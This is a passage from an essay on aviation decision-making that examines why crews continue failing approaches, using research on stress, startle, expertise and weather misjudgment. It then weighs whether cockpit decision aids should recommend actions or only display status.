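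The crew's behaviour fits fatigue about as well as it fits bias. Someone who favours the bias view would point to how the pilots interpreted the weather. The first officer told the controller that the storm was a bit farther off than the controller thought, and said that one wind report was a little better than the last. The flight was late and the airport was in sight, so a diversion would have felt like a loss. A machine could counter such bias by recommending a go-around whenever the crosswind is over the limit, or by flying one itself. But the NTSB named fatigue and stress as contributing factors, and a fatigue researcher told its investigators that tired people tend to keep trying one solution after it has stopped working.

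Naturalistic researchers would say that the captain probably recognised a familiar situation, an airport ahead with a storm to one side, and chose the usual response of landing quickly. If his experience was like that of the pilots at Dallas, it had taught him that this works. His error was to keep to this assessment after the airport disappeared behind cloud and the reported visibility fell from 3,000 feet to 1,600 feet in 80 seconds. A display of wind and visibility over the previous ten minutes might have made the change obvious while leaving the decision to him.

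Woods, Cook and Dekker would look at what made continuing seem sensible. The dispatcher had told the crew to hurry. The controller had said the aircraft's radar was much better than his own, but about a minute later the crew turned away from the airport and could no longer watch it on radar. They accepted a short approach, which left less time for their checks. American's manual didn't specify how far off course an aircraft had to be before the crew must go around, or which pilot should arm the spoilers. Instructors taught that the monitoring pilot should arm them, but in practice captains did.

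On this view, a machine should show pilots and controllers the same weather information and warn the pilots if the spoilers are not armed. Much of the remedy does not require a machine. After the accident, American Airlines made the captain responsible for arming the spoilers and required a go-around from any unstabilised approach. It also banned landings when thunderstorms were near the airport, unless the runway and flight path were clear of their hazards.

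The critics would be wary of basing a machine's design on this one accident. An automated instruction to avoid all heavy weather within 25 km of Dallas would have conflicted with the pilots' decisions in 266 of 297 encounters, or about four times an hour. People on all four sides could accept a simple crosswind display, but they would disagree about whether the machine should also tell the crew what to do.

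The outcome also depended on things that had little to do with the decision to continue. In *American Airlines Response To NTSB Conclusions In Flight 1420 Accident*, published by Breaking Travel News, the airline stressed that the NTSB had found the spoilers to be the most important factor in the crew's failure to stop on the runway. If the spoilers had been up, the same decision might have led to an unpleasant but safe landing that no investigator examined. But a microburst, a violent burst of wind from a storm, was over the runway less than three minutes after the aircraft touched down. If the flight had been two minutes later, it could have met the microburst in the air.

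### Replies to the critics

Investigators need some way to count errors, and the critics' favourite example depends on such a count. Fitts and Jones had to sort their 460 cases by type to find that about half involved confusing one control with another. Woods and Cook accept that researchers can often predict what kinds of error people will make, though not when or how many, and such predictions require categories. The critics have a stronger case against categories that describe a pilot's thoughts, because trained HFACS coders often disagree on them.

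Some decisions are also poor on the information available at the time. After the first officer repeated the wind wrongly, the controller reported it five more times before touchdown. Each report implied a crosswind of more than 22 knots, when the limit was 15 and then 10. The landing broke a rule that American had set in advance, which is clear without knowing how the flight ended. Critics can reply that two tired and busy pilots may not have taken in the numbers. That probably explains the error, and it is a reason to build the crosswind display, but the decision to land was still an error.

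After the accident, the first officer reported that he had said "go around", but the recording has only an unintelligible remark at about that point. His report therefore doesn't prove that someone in the cockpit saw the error at the time. He may be right, but research on hindsight gives some reason for caution, since people misremember what they knew before an event.

Local rationality also has a weakness, because it fits almost any decision. A captain who ignores a limit to get home for dinner is also using what he knows to pursue what he wants. The principle is therefore more useful as an instruction to investigators to keep asking questions until a decision makes sense than as a finding about any particular crew. Woods and Cook still need a standard for judging decisions, because they describe people as "fixated" who keep to an assessment despite opportunities to revise it, and somebody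 outside the situation has to judge what counts as an opportunity.

Accountability is another concern. The law gives the captain final authority over the flight, and passengers can reasonably expect him to answer for how he uses it. If investigators always trace a pilot's error to the people who put him in a difficult position, they will reach managers and designers who had deadlines and budgets and didn't know what would happen either. Woods and colleagues admit this in a parable at the start of their book, in which reformers blame an accident on an organisation's managers and designers instead of its operator. When someone in the crowd reminds the reformers that they have the benefit of hindsight, they have no answer. A sensible compromise is to hold people to limits they knew beforehand, while still asking why those limits were easy to miss.

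The objection is therefore strongest where no such limit exists. It makes it hard to say that the crew of flight 1420 should have diverted at 11:34, when the storm still looked some way off and hurrying was normal practice, but it does little to excuse them for continuing after 11:48.

A fairer test would give experienced pilots the records of many flights, some that crashed and some that landed safely, and stop each record before the outcome. If the pilots could still pick out the bad decisions, the critics' objection would be weaker. Dekker (2002) offers a method for reconstructing how events looked to the people involved, which should help investigators to be fairer, although they would still know whether the flight had crashed.

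## Why experienced crews continue a failing plan under time pressure

Every airline captain knows how to go around, divert or wait for better weather, but captains sometimes continue with the original plan despite signs that another would be safer. Researchers call this a plan continuation error. Depending on which of the four views of error is right, the crew misread the situation, gave in to a bias, mistook an unusual landing for a familiar one, or made a reasonable choice that looks wrong only after a crash.

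### How often crews continue

Orasanu and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the 51 tactical decision errors in the NTSB's 1994 study were plan continuation errors, which would be roughly 38. Most happened during approach and landing, and a few before takeoff. For private and small commercial flying, they cite McCoy and Mickunas, who found plan continuation errors in 62% of accidents in bad weather. They also cite Orasanu, Burian and Hitt, who found them in 35% of the reports about weather decisions that pilots had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

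None of these figures measures the share of flights on which crews wrongly continue. The first covers only accidents for which the NTSB had already blamed the crew, and the 35% comes from pilots who chose to send in a report. The 35% is still useful because the reports describe incidents rather than accidents, and in about two-thirds of those involving such an error, the pilots themselves said they should have done something differently. Their judgement can't have been influenced by a crash, although it may have been influenced by a fright.

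A high rate of continuation among accident crews doesn't show that they behaved differently from other crews, because crews also continue most unstable approaches that end safely. According to *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013), pilots do not call a go-around in 97% of unstable approaches. Even if continuing and going around were equally dangerous, 97% of the accidents after unstable approaches would follow a decision to continue.

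Experiments avoid part of this problem because the experimenter decides in advance when the pilot should change plan. In simulations by Muthard and Wickens, summarised in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)* (Parmar, 2020), pilots failed to revise their flight plan about a third of the time when a hazard appeared. Those who monitored the airspace poorly were the most likely to fail. *A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions* describes two small experiments by Causse and colleagues in which 41.6% and 50% of pilots wrongly continued a landing in an unfavourable wind.

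### Orasanu and Martin's four factors

Orasanu and Martin looked for common features in the NTSB accidents that involved tactical decision errors. They suggested four reasons why the crews continued with their plans: ambiguous cues, underestimated risk, conflicting goals and unexamined consequences.

Cues are often ambiguous because conditions worsen gradually. If the reported visibility falls from five miles to four and then to three and a half, no single report gives the crew a strong reason to change plan. A captain who diverts also has to justify the cost, which is harder when the evidence is unclear. This ambiguity mainly supports those who classify errors by mental step, because the error is in situation assessment. It also supports the critics, who would say that the signal became clear only after the crash.

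Crews may underestimate a risk because they have taken it before without harm. James Reason called this "frequency gambling", meaning that people bet on whatever has worked most often. Orasanu and Martin mention that Schuch, who studied mid-air collisions, concluded that experienced pilots stopped scanning the sky because they had flown so often without incident. Orasanu and Martin also ask whether crews see a diversion as a loss and take risks to avoid it. Both explanations fit the bias view, but naturalistic researchers can explain the complacency equally well as the result of misleading feedback.

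Goals conflict when safety competes with punctuality, fuel costs or the good opinion of other pilots. Continuing the plan offers the fairly certain benefit of an on-time arrival, while an accident is only a possibility. This factor supports the critics, because the airline and its timetable create much of the conflict, and the captain is trying to give the airline what it wants.

A crew may also fail to think through where its plan could lead. Klein called this poor mental simulation, so it fits the naturalistic view, though a reviewer who sorts errors by the step where they occur would call it a fault in choosing a course of action. Orasanu and Martin expect this failure to get worse under stress, when people think of fewer possibilities and fall back on familiar responses.

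The four factors can easily work together. An ambiguous weather report allows crew members to underestimate the risk, and a late departure gives them a reason to do so. Orasanu and Martin offer all four factors as hypotheses. Accident reports rarely show which one mattered most, so researchers need experiments to separate their effects.

### Misread weather or sunk cost?

Private pilots who fly on into cloud are the easiest case to test. If they continue because of sunk cost, they should fly furthest into bad weather when they meet it late in the flight. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) tested this in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*. They had pilots fly a simulated cross-country flight on which the weather deteriorated either early or late, and recorded how long and how far each pilot flew into it before diverting.

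The pilots who met the weather early flew into it for longer than those who met it later, which is the opposite of what the sunk cost explanation predicts. They also gave more optimistic estimates of the conditions. Pilots with less experience also flew for longer and further into the weather. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that misreading the weather and inexperience explain at least some of these flights better than a growing willingness to take risks does.

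They may have been optimistic because, soon after takeoff, they still had the forecast and the clear sky at the departure airfield in mind. Weather is also hard to judge by eye. In another simulator study, *Pilot Weather Assessment*, pilots tended to overestimate the height of the cloud when visibility was good. In Wiegmann and Goh's earlier experiment, the pilots who continued had overestimated the visibility. Some pilots may instead have seen the weather well enough but given a hopeful estimate because they wanted to continue.

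A later experiment gives more support to the sunk cost explanation. Thirty-six licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights, and they broke the visual flight rules on 42% of the flights. When the weather closed in along a coast, pilots who had flown further were more likely to continue. The pilots who continued also tolerated more risk and tended to be better qualified, whereas in the 2002 experiment the more experienced pilots had turned back sooner.

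The two results may both be right. Psychologists usually study sunk cost with short written scenarios, and *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, published in 2025, questions the assumption that different scenarios measure the same tendency. If they don't, there may be no general sunk cost bias, and it would be less surprising if time already flown affected pilots' decisions on one route but not on another. For private pilots, misreading the weather is the better-supported explanation overall, with sunk cost contributing on some flights.

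### How airline pilots weigh safety against the schedule

An airline captain has instruments, a dispatcher and a second pilot, so he is less likely than a private pilot to misjudge cloud by eye, but he also has a timetable to keep. The airline pilots whom Orasanu and colleagues surveyed thought of risk mainly as physical danger, and about a third of their answers about physical danger concerned how pilots themselves contribute to it, including through fatigue and poor decisions. Of all the answers, 16% concerned professional risks, such as losing a job or doing badly on a check flight. Yet delays, costs and professional trouble came up most often in the pilots' routine decisions.

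This shows that airline pilots often have to weigh other goals against safety, but it does not show that they put those goals first. The two scenarios from the same research give better evidence of how pilots resolve the conflict. Most pilots chose to take off despite possible windshear in one, and most chose to divert on Christmas Eve in the other. Of those who took the riskier option in either scenario, 90% added precautions, such as planning a full-power takeoff or asking for priority in the landing queue. They were trying to keep to the schedule while reducing the danger.

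In the takeoff scenario, pilots talked mostly about the weather, and only 4.2% of what they said was about the delay and the line of 20 waiting aircraft. In the approach scenario, however, the pilots who continued talked more about the airport's curfew than those who did not. Across the two scenarios, favourable remarks about conditions made up 12.5% of what pilots who took the riskier option said, compared with 6% for the others.

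Orasanu and colleagues conclude that pilots chose according to how serious they thought the danger was. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why they judged the danger differently. A pilot who has already decided to go may describe the weather as better than it is to justify his decision. He may also not mention the schedule, especially to a researcher, because he knows it shouldn't count.

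At the first event in the approach scenario, 68% of the pilots who eventually diverted considered diverting, compared with 30% of those who continued. Some pilots may have leaned towards diverting from the start, but the gap also fits the idea that pilots are more likely to change plan if they have thought about the alternative before they need it.

The pilots' default was to go ahead unless the danger passed some personal threshold. One said, "Nothing has come up that would make me decide not to make the departure." This default is sensible for an airline, because most flights should depart. But when the weather worsens gradually, a crew can fly well into danger without any single change seeming big enough to require a decision.

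### Continuing after noticing the problem

Some crews continue even after noticing that something is wrong. In August 2019 a Cessna Citation Latitude, a small business jet, overran a runway in Tennessee and caught fire. All five people on board survived. Aviation Week's *Checklist* quotes the NTSB's finding that the pilot continued an unstabilised approach "despite recognizing associated cues". According to the aviation website Code7700, the crew went outside its own limits for a stable approach at least six times. The flying pilot asked whether he needed to go around, and the monitoring pilot, who was his boss, said no. After the accident, both said the approach had been stable.

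Their statements conflict with the NTSB's finding, but the flying pilot must have had some doubt, or he wouldn't have asked. He had clear limits and a safe alternative. He may have continued because he didn't want to overrule his boss, which would be a conflict of goals, or because he took his boss's answer as good evidence that the approach was acceptable, which would be an error of assessment.

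Singh (2025), in *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, offers another explanation for missed go-arounds. Cognitive lockup is a tendency to stay with the current task when a more important one has come up. Singh's review considers the wish to finish a task, how pilots frame the choice, and the perceived disadvantages of switching. All three seem likely to apply to a go-around, because the crew has to give up a nearly complete landing and start a busy new task close to the ground. Singh's shorter article, *Why pilots sometimes persist when it's safer to stop* (The Aeronautical Journal, 2026), starts from the puzzle that pilots who miss go-arounds know the procedure but don't follow it.

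Cognitive lockup explains little unless researchers can measure it separately from the decision to land. Causse and colleagues tried something like this with a card-sorting test, which requires people to abandon a rule once it stops working. In one experiment, pilots who wrongly continued the landing had made more errors on the test, but in a second, failures to abandon the old rule did not predict who would continue. Code7700 argues that most pilots don't recognise when an approach becomes unstable. If that is right, many missed go-arounds are errors of assessment, and lockup could explain only the rest.

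### What stress does to attention and memory

The explanations so far apply to pilots who are thinking normally. Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015), in the NASA review *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, warn that designers of cockpits and procedures tend to assume crews will also think normally in an emergency. In their sense, stress begins when a person becomes anxious because he faces a threat he is not sure he can manage. A difficult task is not necessarily stressful in this sense, and may even improve performance.

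Anxiety disrupts attention. One system in the brain directs attention towards whatever a person is trying to do, and another draws it towards things that are sudden, striking or threatening. Anxiety gives the second system more weight, so an alarm can more easily pull a pilot away from a more important task. Anxious thoughts also take up space in working memory, which holds and combines small amounts of information for a few seconds, so the pilot has trouble doing simple sums and keeping track of the situation as it changes. Research shows that people under stress make decisions more hurriedly and less systematically, and consider fewer options.

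Suppose a captain on approach wants to know whether he has enough fuel to go around, try again and then divert. He has to keep in mind the remaining fuel, the rate of use and two distances. A warning sounds, and by the time he has dealt with it he has forgotten two of the numbers. He can land now without doing the calculation. Stress may therefore favour the current plan because the crew has already worked it out, while any alternative needs fresh thought. Dismukes and colleagues don't test this directly, but it follows from their finding that stress impairs well-practised skills less than deliberate reasoning.

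An analysis of 12 varied airline accidents identified 212 errors by the crews. Poor understanding or assessment of the situation was the largest group, with 50 errors. Poor handling of competing tasks accounted for 36, forgotten actions for another 36 and poor communication for 30. Only 16 were poor decisions or choices of action, and 10 were physical slips in carrying out an action.

These counts support the view that most errors come before the decision itself, but the size of the gap depends partly on how reviewers classify errors. A reviewer could reasonably put a continued approach under either assessment or decision. The NTSB classed 51 of its 302 errors, or 17%, as tactical decisions, compared with 8% in these counts. Dismukes and colleagues suspect that investigators use "poor decision-making" as a catch-all. They also acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of stress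 from those of workload, time pressure and unfamiliarity, since an emergency usually brings all of them at once.

### Startle and indecision

Newer simulator experiments can separate some of these effects. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) distinguished startle, a response to something sudden and threatening, from surprise, a response to something unexpected. Each of 26 professional pilots flew eight short scenarios alone, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. While flying, the pilots listened to numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even, so that delays in their answers would measure how much the event had disrupted their thinking.

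Answers came 49 milliseconds later for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, so going from no startle to the maximum would delay them by about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no clear effect once the researchers had allowed for startle and for differences between the scenarios. Compared with a normal takeoff, the engine failure delayed answers by about a quarter of a second, even after allowing for startle, and reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The effect of the lightning strike soon faded.

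Controlling a damaged aircraft seems to take up more of a pilot's attention than the shock does, at least in a simulator, where nobody is in real danger. More experienced pilots slowed down less. But Chen and colleagues measured attention for 28 seconds after each event and did not ask the pilots to choose between plans, so the experiment shows only that a startled pilot has less capacity for choosing.

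Familiarity with the aircraft may also protect pilots. Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, tested some trainees in a familiar single-engine simulator and others in a less familiar twin-engine one. Urgent events made their flying less accurate than minor instrument faults did, and the effect was much larger in the twin. That difference may not be due to familiarity, because the two groups were made up of different trainees and faced different urgent events, a stall in one aircraft and an engine failure in the other. A stall also disturbs an aircraft's speed and height by itself, and the accuracy measure counted those deviations against the pilot.

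A crew can also continue because it hasn't made up its mind. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory processing sensitivity predicts pilot decision time via indecisiveness*, had 51 cadets fly a simulated Boeing 737 approach with windshear 400 feet above the ground, then say whether they would continue or go around. Cadets who scored high on a questionnaire about sensitivity to sights, sounds and other stimulation took longer to decide, and indecisiveness explained part of the delay.

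Some plan continuation errors may involve no decision to continue. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft at 400 feet is about 34 seconds from the ground, and a crew that stays undecided for that long will land. Zhou and colleagues timed cadets' decisions, which doesn't show whether the slower cadets chose worse. They also compared only the most and least sensitive cadets, so the difference in decision time is probably larger than it would be between two ordinary pilots.

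### Experts who run short of time

If experts decide mainly by recognition, as Klein argues, a shortage of time should do them little harm. An earlier study by Calderwood and colleagues gives this weak support. Three chess masters played about as well in very fast games as in slower ones, while three weaker players played worse in the fast games. However, the study was tiny, and in the slower games the masters' moves were not rated clearly better than the weaker players' moves.

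Vidulich and Tsang (2026) ran a much stronger test in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*. They studied 20 chess grandmasters who had played in both a standard tournament, with about three minutes a move, and a fast one, with about 7.5 seconds. A computer compared each move with the best one it could find. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 of a pawn in the standard games to 0.38 in the fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in the fast games.

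They also studied seven world champions in title matches. The champions' quick moves were generally good when they had plenty of time, but worse when five minutes or less remained before a time limit. So the champions could recognise positions that needed little thought, but they played worse when they had to move quickly in other positions too. *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics*, a 2025 study of basketball players, similarly found that time pressure made both experts and novices less accurate.

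Vidulich and Tsang also describe an experiment by Moxley and colleagues, who asked chess players to think aloud. The stronger players kept the first move they mentioned 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones, where the moves they finally chose were better than their first ideas. An experienced captain's first thought is therefore probably a good guide on a routine approach but a worse one when a storm, a fault and a short runway coincide.

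This evidence counts against the claim that recognition alone makes an expert. It counts less strongly against Klein's full model, which includes mental simulation, because simulation takes time and a player with 7.5 seconds may have to skip it. A chess player also has to choose a new move every turn, whereas an aircraft on approach keeps descending if the crew does nothing. Time pressure may therefore lead to varied mistakes in chess, while the mistake in flying is mostly to continue an approach that should be abandoned.

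Long experience may keep pilots from noticing that they need to think. Vidulich and Tsang cite Clewley and Nixon's analysis of Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had 26,000 flying hours between them and did not recognise that their approach was outside its safety limits. Clewley and Nixon suggest that practising typical events may leave pilots poorly prepared to recognise unusual ones. This fits the naturalistic view's account of when expertise fails.

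### Misjudging the time available

A crew can deliberate only if it knows it has time. Orasanu and Martin class misjudging the time as an error of situation assessment, and stress makes it more likely. According to the magazine Aviation Safety, an anxious pilot can find it difficult even to work out the time remaining to the destination.

Small errors in estimating a storm's speed and distance can produce a large error in its expected arrival time. A storm 15 nautical miles from the airport and moving at 30 knots will arrive in 30 minutes. If it is moving at 45 knots, it will arrive in 20, and if its edge is also 5 miles closer than it looks, in about 13. A crew that needs 15 minutes to land would arrive before the storm in the first two cases, but about two minutes after it in the third.

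Cockpit weather images can cause this kind of error. According to Parmar, the radar images that many private pilots receive by data link can be 14 minutes old, and pilots tend to treat them as current. In that time, a storm moving at 30 knots travels 7 nautical miles.

Crews may continue a failing plan because they overestimate or underestimate how much time they have. A crew that thinks a storm is far away sees no reason to change plan, while one that thinks it has no time may rush to land when it could have waited. The crew of flight 1420 believed it had some time before the storm arrived, but also hurried to beat it.

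A crew also has to know how long its alternatives will last. Suppose an aircraft is circling near its destination with 50 minutes of fuel above its reserve, and the alternate airport is 35 minutes away. The crew has 15 minutes to decide whether to divert. A captain who thinks he has 50 minutes may wait half an hour for the fog to clear, and by then he can no longer reach the alternate without using his reserve, even though he never decided against diverting.

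### What a machine would have to supply

When a private pilot keeps flying towards cloud, the best-supported explanation is that he has misread the weather, so the machine should mainly measure what he is likely to misjudge. It should show the visibility and cloud height ahead, and how old the information is. A sharper weather image alone could make things worse. Parmar describes a study by Beringer and Ball in which pilots with high-resolution radar images were more likely to continue, because they thought they could find a way between the storms.

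Parmar tested a simulated aid that estimated the probability of a route coming within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. People judged routes better with it than with radar alone, and better still when its estimates were more accurate. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* argues for such aids because the risk along a route changes constantly and pilots can't practically calculate it themselves. However, weather forecasters probably can't match the accuracy of the best version Parmar tested without major advances in technology.

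Airline crews facing an uncertain storm are harder to help. They mostly see the danger but disagree about how large it is, and they have to balance it against the other goals of their work. A machine could estimate the risk of each option, including waiting, and show how the risk has changed since the crew chose its plan. This would help the crew notice a series of small changes that might not otherwise prompt it to reconsider. The machine could also show the alternate airport early, since the pilots who diverted tended to consider it early. Managers would still have to provide part of the remedy, because a display can't remove a captain's worry that his airline will criticise him for diverting.

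Airlines set limits for a stable approach. If the pilots haven't noticed that they are outside those limits, a machine can compare the aircraft's speed, height and rate of descent with them and alert both pilots. If the pilots have noticed but are continuing because of lockup, habit or deference to a boss, the alert may still help by giving the junior pilot something to cite when objecting. It may also achieve nothing, since more information is least likely to be enough when the crew already knows it is outside the limits.

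In a sudden emergency, workload and stress probably matter more than bias. Dismukes and colleagues recommend tools that help crews understand a changing situation, keep their place in a checklist, move between tasks, analyse their options and abandon a procedure that no longer fits. A machine that did this would reduce how much crews had to remember, since stress makes memory unreliable. Its alerts would need careful timing, because an anxious pilot is easily distracted and another alarm could make him lose track of the calculation that would have changed his mind.

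Whatever the cause, a crew needs to know how long it has to decide. A display showing how long each alternative will stay open, with a margin for uncertainty, would be more useful than a countdown to empty tanks, which gives the wrong deadline. The captain circling in fog would then see 15 minutes instead of 50.

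## Should a machine recommend a choice or supply information?

Designers distinguish between status displays, which show what is happening, and command displays, which show what to do. For a captain circling in fog, a status display might show that he has 15 minutes left and leave him to decide what to do, while a command display might show an instruction to divert now. Many aids fall in between, for instance by ranking airports or marking doubtful ones in red.

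A computer's recommendation can help a crew under stress, who consider few options and struggle with arithmetic. The computer can compare hundreds of routes in a moment, and worry about hotel costs doesn't affect its choice. But naturalistic researchers fear that pilots who receive a ready-made answer won't notice when it is wrong. Decision aids will sometimes be wrong because they are brittle, meaning that they tend to fail in situations their designers did not foresee.

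### How pilots come to accept a poor route

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a computer tool for changing an aircraft's route in flight. The pilots came from eight airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The tool showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated the time and fuel needed for any route.

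Ten pilots used a version in which they drew every route themselves by clicking on points along the airways. Another ten could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

Each pilot dealt with four problems. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The computer automatically suggested a poor route that went east, between two severe storms that might grow together. It suggested this route because it did not allow for errors in the forecast. Layton and colleagues chose the case to find out whether pilots would allow for those errors themselves.

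One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. With groups this small, a gap as wide as one against four would occur by chance about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, therefore overstates the result when it states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan.

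The pilots' reasoning is better evidence than the count. Nine of the ten who received an automatic suggestion worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew their own and three of those who could ask, so most did not accept the suggestion blindly. Several looked at a western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then took the eastern route because it was the one that remained. One said afterwards he would have preferred the western route.

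These pilots judged the western route strictly but never asked what would happen to the eastern one if the forecast was wrong. The first problem, in which a line of storms lay across a route from Portland to the Chicago area, helps to explain why. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get suggestions from the computer, 18 took its route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes chose that one, and six left more room. This difference is too large to be explained by chance.

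Pilots who drew their own route had to choose it one leg at a time. At one point they had to zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the next leg came to the forecast storms, and some then wondered what would happen if the storms moved north. Pilots who received a finished route from the computer mostly looked at the map of the whole country, saw that the route missed the storms, and were satisfied. The computer's route was acceptable on that occasion, but pilots who checked routes this way would also accept a bad one.

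Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because the design of the tool changed what pilots looked at and which questions occurred to them. They admit they had not predicted that pilots drawing their own routes would leave more room, because they too had failed to consider that the forecast might be wrong.

A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* and concluded that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's thinking can affect how he assesses the situation as well as how he compares the options. The usual safeguard against a brittle machine is to leave the final decision to a person, but this safeguard is weaker if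 the machine has already influenced what that person thinks the problem is.

### What pilots lose without a suggestion

In the second problem, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. Pilots could pass on either side, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, while 19 of the other 20 went north. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots who drew their own routes never opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds.

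Some pilots who drew routes by hand had trouble in the third problem too. One went round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others each made about six attempts before they found a route they liked, which would be a serious drawback in an emergency.

The pilot who chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion planned it one point at a time. He compared two possible next points, took the one farther from a storm, and then did the same again from there. Each choice was reasonable, but together they led him between the two severe storms. He never compared the whole route with one to the west.

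Withholding suggestions to keep pilots involved therefore uses more fuel on ordinary flights, and pilots may still choose badly on a difficult one. An extra 3% of fuel is a small cost for avoiding two severe storms, but an airline would pay it often and meet such storms rarely. The better policy depends on how often the computer's advice is dangerous and how often pilots accept it when it is.

### Wrong advice about ice

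The route planner study varied how much help pilots received, so it did not directly compare a command display with a status display. Human factors researcher Nadine Sarter and her colleague Schroeder made that comparison for ice on the aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), including Sarter, describe the experiment in a progress report on a system that detects ice and helps pilots deal with it.

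Ice can make either the wing or the tail stall, and pilots can't easily tell which is at risk. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, but they can't see the tail from the cockpit. Mistaking one stall for the other is dangerous because the right responses are nearly opposite. The pilot lowers the nose and adds power for a wing stall, but generally pulls back and raises the flaps for a tail stall.

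Sarter and Schroeder divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. One group had no aid, the second had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed how to respond. The aid was right 70% of the time.

Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when pilots used the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

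Bragg and colleagues give one example of the size of the effect. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They don't say which display the last two figures refer to. The 89% is also what eight stalls in nine approaches would give, so it may rest on very few cases. But if the figures are roughly right, the aid as tested did more harm than good:

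Stall rate with the aid = (0.7 × 18%) + (0.3 × 89%) ≈ 39%

It would have to be right about 83% of the time just to match having no aid.

A plausible reason the command display did more harm is that it let pilots act without thinking the problem through. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to decide what to do, and while he is thinking he may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should with ice there, and so catch the mistake. An instruction to pull back gives him nothing to compare with what he feels through the controls. Klein made much the same point when he asked for machines to give the background to their recommendations.

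Deciding how to respond to a status display takes time, which a pilot may not have. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better for a problem as urgent as a stall, even if pilots sometimes take the wrong action. They prefer a status display when there is time to think or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle the case they studied, because ice near the ground can be urgent and a wrong response to it can kill everyone on board.

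### How reliable a recommendation has to be

The choice between the two displays depends on how much the command display gains when the machine is right and how much it loses when the machine is wrong. Let p be the probability that the machine is right, G the reduction in failures from recommending instead of informing when it is right, and L the increase when it is wrong. Recommending is better if:

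p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as:

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose that pilots stall at the following rates. These numbers are invented, although they follow the pattern that Sarter and Schroeder found.

| | Status display | Command display |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | 15% | 10% |
| Machine is wrong | 60% | 90% |

Compared with the status display, the command display lowers the stall rate by 5 percentage points when the machine is right and raises it by 30 when the machine is wrong. It therefore reduces stalls overall only if the machine is right more than 30 / 35, or about 86%, of the time. At 70% accuracy, pilots stall on 28.5% of approaches with the status display and 34% with the command display. At 95%, they stall on about 17% with the status display and 14% with the command display.

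The threshold depends heavily on the circumstances. If pilots have so little time that 40% of them stall even with an accurate status display, the gain from recommending rises to 30 points and the threshold falls to 50%. If instead a stall after wrong information does three times as much harm as any other, perhaps because it happens closer to the ground, the loss counts as 90 and the threshold rises to about 95%.

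A brittle machine makes this sum harder to use, because its errors are concentrated in unusual situations. Suppose that an aid advises on 1,000 flights, of which 990 are routine and ten are unusual. It is right on every routine flight but on only four of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 99.4%, but it is right only 40% of the time on the unusual flights, where the crew most needs help and where it would do better to supply information. The route planner had the same fault. Its suggestions were acceptable in three of the four problems, but not in the most dangerous one.

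One remedy is to display the machine's confidence level. Bragg and colleagues planned a display of the icing system's current reliability, and researchers later tested the idea on two groups of 15 instructor pilots. Pilots who saw continually updated figures for the system's confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. Such a display should help when the machine can measure its uncertainty, for example when its sensor readings are noisy, but it can't warn pilots about something the machine leaves out.

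### A full airport at Hanover

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a machine leaves something out. Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines, all but two of them first officers, each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone. A tablet beside them showed a table of nearby airports, with the weather and runway at each, the time needed to get there and the fuel left on arrival.

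The tablet had four versions, each used by eight pilots. The baseline version had only the table. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third made no recommendations but marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red throughout the flight. The fourth gave these hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The recommendations came from a formula that scored each airport on fixed criteria, which pilots could edit.

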